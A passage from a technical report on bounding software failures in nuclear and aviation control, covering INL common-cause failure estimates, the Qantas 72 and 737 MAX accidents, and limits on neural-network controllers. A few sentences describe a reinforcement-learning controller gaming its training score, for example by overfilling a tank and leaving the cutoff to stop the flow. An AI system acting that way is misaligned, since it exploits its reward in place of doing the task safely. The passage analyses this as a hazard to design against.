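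The results are sensitive to small changes in the grades. If the analysts had given the eight bistable processors an A for separation instead of the slightly better A+, their share would have risen from 0.429 to 0.568. Adding the share for one division would bring the total to 1.136, and the formula would then give a negative probability that a processor fails alone. An earlier INL estimate shows the same sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues used the same total failure probability for a bistable processor, but put the probability of a common failure of all divisions at 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, about a ninth of the later figure of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵.

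Bao and colleagues then added the new systems to a model of a generic pressurised water reactor and compared them with the original analogue systems.

| Result | Analogue | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fails to trip, per demand | 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Emergency equipment gets no start signal, per demand | 6.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Core damage after a general transient, per year | 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.77 × 10⁻⁷ |
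| Core damage after a medium coolant leak, per year | 6.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.98 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Core damage after a small coolant leak, per year | 7.78 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.51 × 10⁻⁸ |

Bao and colleagues describe the improvement in the trip system as about 50%, although their figures give 70%. More than 95% of the remaining failures come from control rods that stick. They conclude that shared software defects hardly matter, because the design is highly redundant and its components are reliable.

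The numbers do not support that explanation. All 16 logic processors fail together with a probability of 1.06 × 10⁻⁴, more than 80 times the result for the whole system, and redundancy does not protect against a defect in every copy. The tree must credit some other way to trip the reactor. Manual action by operators would not be enough, because other entries in the results imply that it fails about once in 100 attempts. That would leave a probability of about 10⁻⁶, enough to nearly double the total. The tree may credit a separate, diverse trip system, but Bao and colleagues do not name one in their account of the result. If it does, the diverse system makes the software defect unimportant, and the conclusion would not apply to a plant without one.

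The comparison also changes more than the technology. The original trip system had two trains, and the new one has four divisions. For the emergency equipment, a detailed fault tree replaced a single figure that Bao and colleagues call conservative. Some of the apparent gain therefore comes from extra redundancy and a more detailed model, and could have appeared without any software.

### The case for and against risk estimates

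The best argument for estimating the risk is that defences cost money and plants have many possible defects. In *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a conference version of the study, Bao, Zhang and colleagues object to the view that every common-cause failure needs a diverse backup, since some of these failures hardly change the frequency of core damage. A model can help a designer decide whether four divisions are worth more than two, or where a dissimilar device would do most good. Bao and colleagues also argue that assuming every shared failure will happen hides the safety benefits of a digital system. If that discourages owners from replacing worn analogue equipment, caution about software could leave a plant less safe.

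Such comparisons can be useful even when the absolute estimates are poor. If two designs use the same software and only one has an independent way to trip the reactor, that design has the advantage whether the software fails once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000. Errors in an estimate are much more likely to change a decision that compares it with a fixed limit.

The NRC limits added core damage frequency to 10⁻⁶ per year. In INL's model, the sequences that begin with a failure to trip add about 0.14 per year if the trip never works, which is more than 100,000 times the limit. Even with a manual trip that works 99 times in 100, the added frequency is more than 1,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, a shared defect would have to defeat every means of tripping on fewer than about 7 in a million demands. Showing that by testing would take some 660,000 failure-free demands. The estimate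 of 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ for the logic processors is about 15 times too high to meet the limit on its own.

Setting the probability to 1 is therefore an honest way to dismiss defects in systems that matter little. For a reactor trip system, the owner needs either a diverse way to trip the reactor or a small probability, which would rest on estimated human error and letter grades. Nobody has compared enough predictions of this kind with actual software failures to know whether they are right to within a factor of ten, so reporting them to three or four significant figures makes them look better supported than they are.

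The method is even less developed for spurious operation. INL's framework has a category for unneeded commands, but the case study calculates only failures to act. An analyst would have to build new trees, include defects that reach only two divisions, and estimate how often false commands occur per year instead of per demand. The plant model would also need to include the resulting accident sequences, some of which may never have been analysed.

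## Aviation accidents in which the assumed limit failed

Aviation regulators require manufacturers to show that the worse a failure's effect on the aircraft, the less likely the failure is. To judge how bad the effect could get, engineers often rely on an authority limit, which restricts how far a system can move a control surface. They may also limit how long the system can act, or at what speeds and heights.

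Such a bound depends on several premises, and two investigated cases show how they can fail. In 2008, the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pushed the aircraft's nose down in cruise. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down.

| Premise | Qantas 72 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejects false inputs | Failed | Failed |
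| It acts only once | It acted twice, less strongly the second time | Failed |
| Its authority is what the analysts assumed | Held | Failed |
| Pilots correct it promptly | The limit did not depend on this | Failed |
| Engineers chose the right severity category | Held | Failed |

### How false data passed the filter on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, the A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced this to false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers are designed to lower the nose.

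ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) explains how the false values got through. Three data units each supplied the computers with an angle of attack from a separate sensor. For most measurements the computers used the middle of the three values, so one wild value had little effect. Airbus treated angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The computers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, and filtered it as follows:

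1. They limited how fast the average could change.
2. If value 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle of the three, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any value stayed wrong for more than 1 second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted one new average without the usual limit on its rate of change and without checking values 1 and 2 against the middle value.

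The last step let false data through if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. Airbus reproduced the first dive in simulations using this pattern.

| Time from first spike | Value from unit 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First spike starts | About 2.3°, held from before |
| Less than 1 s | Spike ends, too soon for the computers to reject the unit | Still 2.3° |
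| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | About 26°, the average with unit 2 |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |
| About 3 s | Normal | Low enough to end the nose-down command |

The limit on the rate of change, meant to reduce the effect of sudden false values, then made the error last longer by slowing the return to the correct value. About 0.4 seconds of bad data therefore produced a nose-down command lasting about 1.8 seconds.

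Two functions responded to the false angle. One protected against stalling and could move the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, by about 4° in those conditions. The other countered a tendency to pitch up at high speed and could add 6°. Together they moved the elevators 10°.

A larger spike would have done less harm. If the average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection, leaving only the 6° command. With unit 2 at 2.3°, reaching that average would have required a spike of about 58°. An engineer who tested the filter only with the largest possible error could have missed the worst case.

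### Why the redundant computers did not help

Each of the A330's three primary flight computers had a command channel and a monitoring channel. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both worked from the specification that contained the flawed filter. All the computers also received the same false data from unit 1, which had marked it as valid.

The two channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, so their calculations briefly disagreed. The monitoring detected this and took the first computer off elevator control about two seconds after the dive began, when the command was nearly over. The second computer took over with the same filter and commanded another dive less than three minutes later.

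The second dive was smaller because the accumulating faults switched the aircraft to the simpler mode and removed the stall protection. The monitoring therefore limited repetition, but it acted too late to prevent either dive.

### The limits that held, and the injuries

The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizontal in the first dive, and the aircraft descended 690 feet in 23 seconds. The captain was already pulling back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then recovered normally. The elevator movement stayed within the authority of the two functions, and the command ended by itself.

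Other limits would have protected the aircraft near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after 2 seconds of high angle-of-attack readings, but the computers would reject a faulty unit after 1 second. The other function worked only above about two-thirds of the speed of sound, with the flaps and landing gear up. Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet and found that the aircraft would lose less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

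The first dive nevertheless injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and at least 23 were out of their seats. At the peak acceleration the flight recorder measured, an unrestrained person would rise a metre towards the ceiling in about half a second, so a two-second command was easily long enough to injure people without seat belts, even though the aircraft could recover from it.

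In its safety assessment, Airbus had already considered a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. It classified the event as "hazardous", which covers serious injury or death among a relatively small proportion of the people aboard, rather than "catastrophic", which covers loss of the aircraft. ATSB agreed with that classification. The bound on severity therefore held, although it allowed many people aboard to be injured. However, Airbus had wrongly assumed that false data from a single unit could not cause the command. It had identified only one possible cause, which was two units failing together.

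Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct value from sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the filter, adding the 1.2-second period, and concluded that the new filter could handle single failures, including spikes. The supplier's failure analysis did not include repeated spikes, and European regulators told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not usually look closely at a change of this kind.

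The ATSB calculated a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour from one such event in over 28 million hours. That is within the European guidance for hazardous failures, which allows up to 10⁻⁷, but about 36 times Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one event per billion hours to one per five million. The record is therefore consistent with the guidance but does not show that the design met it.

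Airbus first told pilots how to switch off a data unit that behaved this way. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault in December 2008, its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and no dive followed. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second period from the filter and added a check that rejects a unit if its angle of attack oscillates. This restored the assumption that one faulty unit cannot cause a dive. The ATSB describes changes to the filtering but none to the 10° of elevator authority, so any false value that passes the new filter could still move the elevators as far as before.

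### What MCAS did

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 lost control shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs.

Boeing had given this model a new function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At high angles of attack, the aircraft tended to pitch up, and pilots needed too little force on the control column to raise the nose further. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevators. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian transport safety agency, explains that MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the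 autopilot off.

The aircraft had two flight control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS ran in only one computer at a time and used only the sensor on that computer's side. The active computer alternated from flight to flight. MCAS did not compare the two sensors' readings, although a comparison could have revealed a false one. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the investigators concluded MCAS relied too much on a single sensor.

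Boeing also removed an existing safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to move it nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, a pilot's natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the movement.

The software received a high angle-of-attack reading and moved the stabiliser by the amount Boeing had specified. Better programming would not have prevented either accident, because the specification allowed one false input to trigger that movement.

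### How the authority grew

Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6°, but later raised the limit to 2.5°. According to AirInsight, which quotes KNKT's conclusions, the limit rose as Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. A tail surface produces less force at lower speed, so it has to move further to have the same effect.

According to *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a press account of KNKT's findings reposted on a pilots' forum, Boeing did not update its safety assessment of the stabiliser in time for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reassess the change. The FAA therefore had a bound for a smaller stabiliser movement than the aircraft could make.

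### How repeated commands got past the limit

Even the 2.5° limit applied only to a single activation, not to the whole flight. The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but doing so also reset it. If the angle of attack still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

Boeing assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the stabiliser all the way to its neutral position. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by L each time, and the pilots undo only r of that before the next activation. After n activations, the stabiliser has moved

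nL − (n − 1)r

from where it started. If L is 2.5° and the pilots undo 1.5° each time, the total reaches 5.5° after four activations, although no single activation exceeds its limit. With the original L of 0.6°, the same pilots could have undone each movement completely. The larger authority therefore also made repetition more dangerous.

Partial correction could be worse than none. If the false reading stayed high and the pilots never touched the trim switches, nothing would reset MCAS, so it would move the stabiliser only once. Each short correction reset MCAS and allowed another movement. The figures are only illustrative, because the actual amounts varied with speed and angle of attack, but they show why a limit on each command does not bound the total. Designers also need to limit the number of commands or their sum. The same applies to a controller that adds a safe amount of feedwater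 each time it acts but has no limit on how often it acts.

### The pilots as the last limit

Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous". On the European scale that Airbus used for the A330, a major failure can be up to 100 times as frequent as a hazardous one. AirlineRatings reports that, because of this classification, Boeing did not test the full 2.5° movement in a simulator or examine repeated false activations.

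The failure's "major" category was hard to correct because it exempted Boeing from the simulator tests of repeated activation that might have shown the failure was more severe.

Following FAA guidance, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds to a change in flight conditions. The Lion Air pilots took longer. They were dealing with other warnings, and Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS.

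The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. A stall warning shook the control column for about 96 minutes, from take-off to landing. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself and cut the power to its motor. He had radioed an urgency message more than two minutes earlier. When he later restored the power, the movements resumed, and he cut it again for the rest of the flight.

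That crew corrected the problem, but far more slowly than Boeing had assumed and with help from an extra person in the cockpit. The captain reported afterwards that the instruments had disagreed, but he did not tell the engineer that the column shaker had activated or that he had cut the power.

The Ethiopian crew also cut power to the electric stabiliser trim. KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings describes four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The left sensor had reached 74.5° while the right one showed 15.3°. The crew followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser but then could not trim the aircraft by hand. An analysis that relies on human correction therefore has to show how long people take to recognise the problem and that they can still physically correct it afterwards.

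### Restoring a limit on the 737 MAX

KNKT recommended that Boeing redesign MCAS to suit a wider range of pilots and activate the alert that shows when the two sensors disagree, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column.

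Each change corrects a different assumption. Comparing the sensors gives MCAS a way to reject a false input. With only two sensors, MCAS cannot tell which is right, but it does not need to if switching it off is acceptable. Limiting MCAS to one activation per event means that the limit on a single command also limits the total. This alone would be weak against a flickering reading, as on Qantas 72, because each flicker could count as a new event, so the sensor comparison matters here too. Limiting stabiliser movement gives the pilots more time, because they can keep control with the column while they work out what has gone wrong.

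The redesign could still fail if both sensors were wrong in the same way. The bound would then depend on the other two changes, which do not require correct input. This makes the redesign stronger than the A330 repair, at least on paper, because Airbus improved the filter but did not change the system's control authority.

### How far two accidents can be generalised

Investigators reconstructed both accidents in unusual detail, so the accidents are good evidence that these premises can fail and of how they fail. One example disproves the claim that a per-command limit always bounds the total. But these accidents were chosen because a limit failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often limits fail. Both also began with false angle-of-attack data, so relying on them may overstate the importance of sensor checks for other controllers.

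A count of accidents would include the two dives but omit the times the limits worked, which are rarely investigated. The data unit on the Qantas aircraft had already produced the same kind of fault in September 2006. Spurious stall warnings continued for half an hour, but the crew reported no effect on the flight path. Even on the accident flight, the computers filtered out almost all the false spikes.

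From Boeing's records, KNKT lists 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 in which the stall warning shook the control column, 26 of them on older 737s without MCAS. Most of the 30 crews turned back or diverted, and five continued to their destinations. KNKT does not give the number of false warnings, so the list cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for the sensors. On the older aircraft, a false reading could shake the column, but there was no MCAS to move the stabiliser. Similar sensor faults could therefore have different consequences, depending on what Boeing had allowed the software to move.

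## Which parts of the method survive when the controller is learned

MCAS could turn a false reading into a dive only because Boeing had let it move the stabiliser, and the same would have been true if Boeing had trained MCAS on flight data instead of programming it. Engineers may therefore be able to bound a learned controller without knowing how it will fail. But the nuclear method also depends on assumptions about when failures happen, who notices them and whether the software stays the same, and several of these are weaker for a learned controller.

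### How a network learns to control a valve

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose a network reads five measurements, such as water level and steam flow, and chooses a valve position. Its first layer multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. It does this 64 times, with different weights each time. A second layer does the same with those 64 results, and a final step combines its results into one valve position. Even this small network has 4,609 adjustable numbers.

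Engineers can train it to imitate. They collect N records of plant conditions xᵢ and the valve positions uᵢ that a good controller chose, and measure the network's average error:

(1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − uᵢ)²,

where f(xᵢ) is the position the network would choose. A computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect this error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process thousands of times.

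In reinforcement learning, the network instead controls a simulated plant and receives a score based on, for example, how close it keeps the water level to its setpoint. The computer adjusts the weights to favour commands that led to higher scores. Engineers usually freeze the weights before installing the network, but a controller can keep learning in service.

Nobody can list such a network's failures by reading it. An engineer who suspected the faulty density table could check its entry for 150 °C against a reference book. A network has no such entry, because each weight contributes to many outputs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on aviation certification, explains that the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also treats networks as non-deterministic, which is misleading.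 A network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can trace that output to a requirement.

Testing cannot fill the gap because a network, like most digital controllers, has far too many possible inputs. Mathematical proof can help because it can cover every input in a stated range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early proof tool, Reluplex, which researchers used to prove ten properties of networks designed for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But a proof covers only the properties that engineers wrote down, and someone still has to show that those properties keep the plant safe.

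Developers also have to show that they checked the network throughout its operating conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests dividing those conditions into small cells and checking each one, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Ten measurements with ten ranges each make ten billion cells, so even a billion training records would leave at least 90% empty. Many cells describe physically impossible conditions, such as full steam flow from a cold reactor, but the developers have to show which ones.

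Errors also tend to cluster in unfamiliar conditions, because training reduces the average error and rare conditions contribute little to it. Suppose one record in 10,000 comes from a particular kind of disturbance, and the network misplaces the valve by half its travel in every such record. This adds the same amount to the average squared error as misplacing the valve by 0.5% of its travel in every record, so the overall score may look excellent. Simulation can supply more examples of disturbances, but only of the kinds someone chose to simulate, and any errors in the simulator will carry over into the examples.

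Conventional software has some of the same problems, and the NRC already lists "emergent behavior" among the sources of common-cause failure. The nuclear method never depended on a complete list of software faults.

### A bound that ignores the controller

A bound on everything the actuators can do needs no list of failure modes. Suppose a network controls the inlet valve of a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres. The valve passes at most 0.05 cubic metres of water a second. If h is the water level and the two flows are q(in) and q(out), then

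dh/dt = (q(in) − q(out)) / 2 ≤ 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 metres a second.

An independent cutoff has its own level sensor and shut-off valve. It stops the flow 8 seconds after the water reaches the trip level. The level can rise by at most 0.025 × 8 = 0.2 metres in that time, so the tank will not overflow if the trip level is at least 0.2 metres below the rim.

The calculation uses no information about the network, so the result would be the same if the network froze, oscillated, responded to a false reading or opened the valve for reasons that nobody works out. In the notation used earlier, the set A of unwanted actions contains every pattern of inflow between 0 and 0.05 cubic metres a second, so training determines which of those patterns the network produces but cannot add any to the set.

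Unlike the original limit on MCAS, the bound also covers repeated commands. The cutoff responds to the water level, which reflects every earlier command, so a network that reopens its valve 100 times cannot exceed the bound as long as the cutoff works.

The 8 seconds must include the sensor's delay and the shut-off valve's closing time. If the valve closes steadily over the last 6 seconds, the level rises by only 0.125 metres, so 0.2 is slightly pessimistic. A sensor that reads 3 centimetres low would use up some of that difference. With an inlet valve that passed 0.08 cubic metres a second, the tank would need up to 0.32 metres of margin, even if the network were unchanged.

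A tank is an easy case because a high level does not make the water rise faster. Suppose a deviation in another process doubles every 4 seconds even without a command. A deviation of 0.1 metres would grow to 0.4 metres during the 8 seconds, and a controller pushing at the same 0.025 metres a second would add another 0.43 metres. Engineers can still calculate a bound, but it is about four times as large and depends on how well they know the growth rate.

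The cutoff also relies on the shut position being safe. If the tank supplies cooling water, running dry may be worse than overflowing, and a cutoff that shuts the inlet cannot stop the tank from emptying. The owner would need a second water supply that the network does not control.

### Outputs and their worst case

The method has six premises that matter here, and they fare differently depending on how the owner uses the network.

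| Premise | Frozen network | Network that keeps learning | Network that advises operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers know every output | Holds | Holds | Fails unless the advice is restricted |
| One worst case covers the rest | Holds for positions, weaker for patterns over time | Same | Fails unless the advice is restricted |
| Failure occurs only as an initiating event | Weakens | Weakens | Fails |
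| Failure announces itself | Weakens | Weakens further | Fails |
| Protection is independent | Holds if designers keep it separate | Holds, but demands on it may change | Weakens |
| Software stays as approved | Holds | Fails | Depends on the supplier's updates |

Training a controller does not change which equipment it is wired to, so a network that drives one feedwater valve can command only the positions that valve can take. But if the owner wants one network to coordinate 20 actuators, that network could command any of the 3.5 billion combinations that segmentation reduced to 400 in the earlier count. Designers can train a separate network for each group of equipment, but if they train them all on the same simulator, the networks may share its errors. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British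 and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), also mentions possible common-cause failure among AI systems installed at several reactor sites.

Arguments about the worst valve position come from the physics of the plant, so they hold for any controller. Patterns of valve movement over time need more care, because reinforcement learning can find patterns that no programmer would write. If rapid valve movement scores slightly better in a simulator that leaves out pipe damage, the network may learn to move the valve rapidly. An engineer therefore can't dismiss a pattern just because it looks like an implausible fault.

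For some plants, one calculation can cover every pattern of commands. In the earlier pressure example, swinging the valve smoothly raised the pressure by about 3 bar. The worst pattern switches the valve abruptly between shut and open each time the pressure reaches a peak or trough. The peak pressure rise approaches 1/(1 − M) bar, where M is the fraction by which the pressure overshoots after a single sudden opening. Here M is 0.73, so the peak is about 3.7 bar. No sequence of commands can push the pressure beyond this, provided the pressure responds in proportion to the valve's movement. For less regular plants, the engineer has to search for the worst pattern by simulation, or fit hardware that limits how quickly the valve can reverse.

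### Errors during disturbances

The NRC's practice of analysing a spurious operation as an initiating event on its own does not suit a learned controller well, because the controller's errors may coincide with abnormal plant states. Suppose a network gives a harmful command once per million hours of normal operation but once per 100 hours of disturbed operation, and the plant is disturbed for ten hours a year. About 92% of the harmful commands would then come during disturbances, and an analysis that began only from normal operation would miss them.

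The disturbance doesn't change the tank's bound unless it adds another source of water or disables the cutoff. For a reactor, engineers would also have to calculate the effects of the unwanted action from disturbed starting states, as Finnish rules already require for control systems.

The American judgement that shared design defects are too unlikely for the design basis is also harder to defend for a network. A developer may find in testing that the network gets one decision in 10,000 wrong. If it makes a decision every second and the tests are representative, it will be wrong about nine times a day. Most of these errors would be harmless because the next command would correct them, but an owner can hardly call an error too unlikely for the design basis after measuring how often it happens. Conservative assumptions seem more appropriate, at least until the owner can show that harmful errors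 are much rarer.

It is also unclear whether such an error counts as a latent design defect. BTP 7-19 defines software broadly enough to cover a network. But if the specification requires 99.99% accuracy and the network achieves it, the developer can argue that the network meets its specification even when it opens a valve by mistake.

### Noticing the error

Operators can usually tell when an ordinary feedwater controller goes wrong, because they know that a low water level should make the valve open. The three regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise logic circuits and recognise when one malfunctions, whereas many AI systems give little information about how they reach an output. Operators may therefore second-guess a good system, or come to trust it so completely that they stop checking it and no longer provide an effective backup.

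The effect of a learned controller's error can still be obvious. If the network overfills the tank, a separate gauge shows the level rising, and the automatic cutoff can act on that reading alone. But if the network keeps the level 5 centimetres too high, operators may assume there is a good reason. If a bound relies on operators to stop a pump, it has to allow for the time they take to decide whether the controller is wrong.

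The regulators suggest that new displays may need to show the uncertainty in an AI system's performance, with alarms when that performance looks questionable. This would help if the alarms worked in unfamiliar conditions, but the network's estimate of its uncertainty may also be poor in those conditions.

### Demands on the protection

Designers can keep the cutoff independent by giving it separate sensors, logic and valves, as they would for a conventional controller. But the way they train the network can affect how often the cutoff has to act. If the simulator includes the cutoff and the score doesn't penalize triggering it, the network may learn to fill the tank as fast as possible and let the cutoff stop the flow.

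If the cutoff fails once in 1,000 demands, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years with one demand a year, and about once in three years with one demand a day. The 0.2-metre margin is correct in both cases, but it applies only when the cutoff works. A bound that relies on active protection therefore still depends on likelihood, through how often demands occur and how reliable the protection is.

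Designers can penalise cutoff demands during training, and operators can count them afterwards. An overflow pipe that can carry 0.05 cubic metres a second would be even better, because it has no moving parts and works however often the network overfills the tank.

### Learning after approval

A frozen network stays as fixed after approval as any other program, and engineers can confirm this by comparing the installed weights with the approved ones. But changes in the plant, such as a new sensor or an ageing heat exchanger, can make the training data unrepresentative, which is known as data drift. The three regulators expect that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance for this reason, and warn that retraining can introduce new biases.

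When engineers change a line in an ordinary program, they can often work out which functions the change affects. Retraining may change all 4,609 numbers in the example network, so the engineers may have to repeat every test. A controller that updated itself each night would have 365 versions a year, and tests of one version would provide little evidence about the next.

The output bound holds even if the controller keeps learning, because the inlet valve still passes no more than 0.05 cubic metres a second. But engineers can no longer rely on what they learned by observing an earlier version, such as how often it made harmful errors or triggered the cutoff. Such a controller therefore needs a bound that depends as little as possible on those observations, and the overflow pipe depends on them less than the cutoff does.

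### Advice to operators

A network that advises operators has no actuators of its own, but its advice can affect anything the operators can control. If it can recommend any action, the set of unwanted actions includes almost everything in the plant. Designers can make the set manageable by letting the network choose only from a short list, such as five setpoints that engineers have already analysed.

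Advice also breaks the assumption that failure occurs only as an initiating event, because operators are especially likely to want help when something has already gone wrong. Safety analyses often assume that operators will correct a controller's mistakes, but operators who are following the network's advice no longer provide an independent check on it.

An AI system can cause spurious operation without sending a command to any equipment, and the harm may take months to appear. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine plant and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips spuriously more often, each trip leads to a reactor trip, and the reactor's safety systems have to respond more often than they should. The bound has to come from outside the AI system, for example from automatic protection that still works when operators follow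 bad advice.

### Official statements on limiting consequences

The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC come close to endorsing the output bound in a paper that they say is neither a requirement nor guidance. They suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI system's inputs and outputs, so that engineers rely on the wider architecture instead of the AI component. They add that restricting the outputs may make it possible to eliminate the consequences of an unexpected failure. They say developers who remain uncertain about the AI should consider whether the consequences are tolerable or whether an independent and sufficiently reliable system could manage them.

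The regulators set no acceptance limit, although it is the most important number. They also accept that the approach will not always work. In some applications, conventional equipment could not prevent the consequences of AI failure. In others, the consequences may be so severe that owners would find it very hard to justify using AI.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The tank and its cutoff are an example of the third case. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, includes the same case in the scope of part 2 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned guidance document.

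EASA's approach relies more on evidence that the AI works as intended. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for more assurance as the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI increase. It also says that software tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This works for a design tool because an engineer has time to check the results. A valve controller's commands take effect within seconds, so any independent check on them has to be automatic.

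### General principles and unfinished standards

Most of what the authorities have published covers AI development and oversight in general. The three nuclear regulators say that no method yet exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component fails, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. This supports limiting the consequences of failure, because the usual alternative, claiming a low failure rate, is ruled out.

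But they also say developers should understand how an AI system may fail in order to show that the whole system is safe. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, similarly told a workshop in September 2026 that the agency needs to understand how an applicant's AI "could fail", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. An argument that ignores the cause of a wrong command is still compatible with this if engineers concentrate on failures that could defeat the bound, such as a false sensor signal that causes errors in both the network and its cutoff, and they do not need to explain every other error.

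The NRC has so far found little need for new rules. A review published in October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification. The NRC summarises the review on a page updated on 5 November 2026, which now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The agency is working with French and German organisations on software that reads event reports, and its other examples include planning inspections and analysing regulatory documents. None of these involves a network controlling a reactor. The NRC also plans to publish a refreshed AI strategy for 2027 and beyond.

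The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is part of a series that presents good practices and practical examples, so, unlike SSR-2/1, it does not set requirements.

Aviation authorities have gone further towards detailed rules. EASA acknowledges that developers may be unable to fully specify a learning system's behaviour in requirements, and that operators may trust it too much or too little. It also says that putting a human "in the loop" alone is not enough, which the 737 MAX accidents support. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial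 Intelligence for Aviation*.

In June, EASA (2026) also extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a joint standard with SAE International, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026.

| Text | Latest status found |
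|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, requirements | ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, examples | ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft on 11 April 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA proposed it on 10 November 2025 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| Reinforcement-learning supplement to ED-324 | Draft, due on 30 June 2027 |

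Reinforcement learning is a natural way to train a controller, so its late date matters. When ED-324 appears, a developer who follows it may still lack agreed guidance on a network that learned by trial and error in a simulator.

### Whether a bounded controller can still do its job

A bound that covers every possible output may leave the controller with too little authority to be useful. Engineers can limit how far a valve can move so that even the worst command is harmless, but if the valve can then barely move, a network is unnecessary to control it.

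The tank shows when this becomes a real problem. If customers can draw D cubic metres a second, the inlet must be able to supply at least D or the tank may run dry. If the tank has area S, a margin m above the trip level and a cutoff that takes T seconds, the inlet may pass no more than mS/T. The owner can meet both conditions only if

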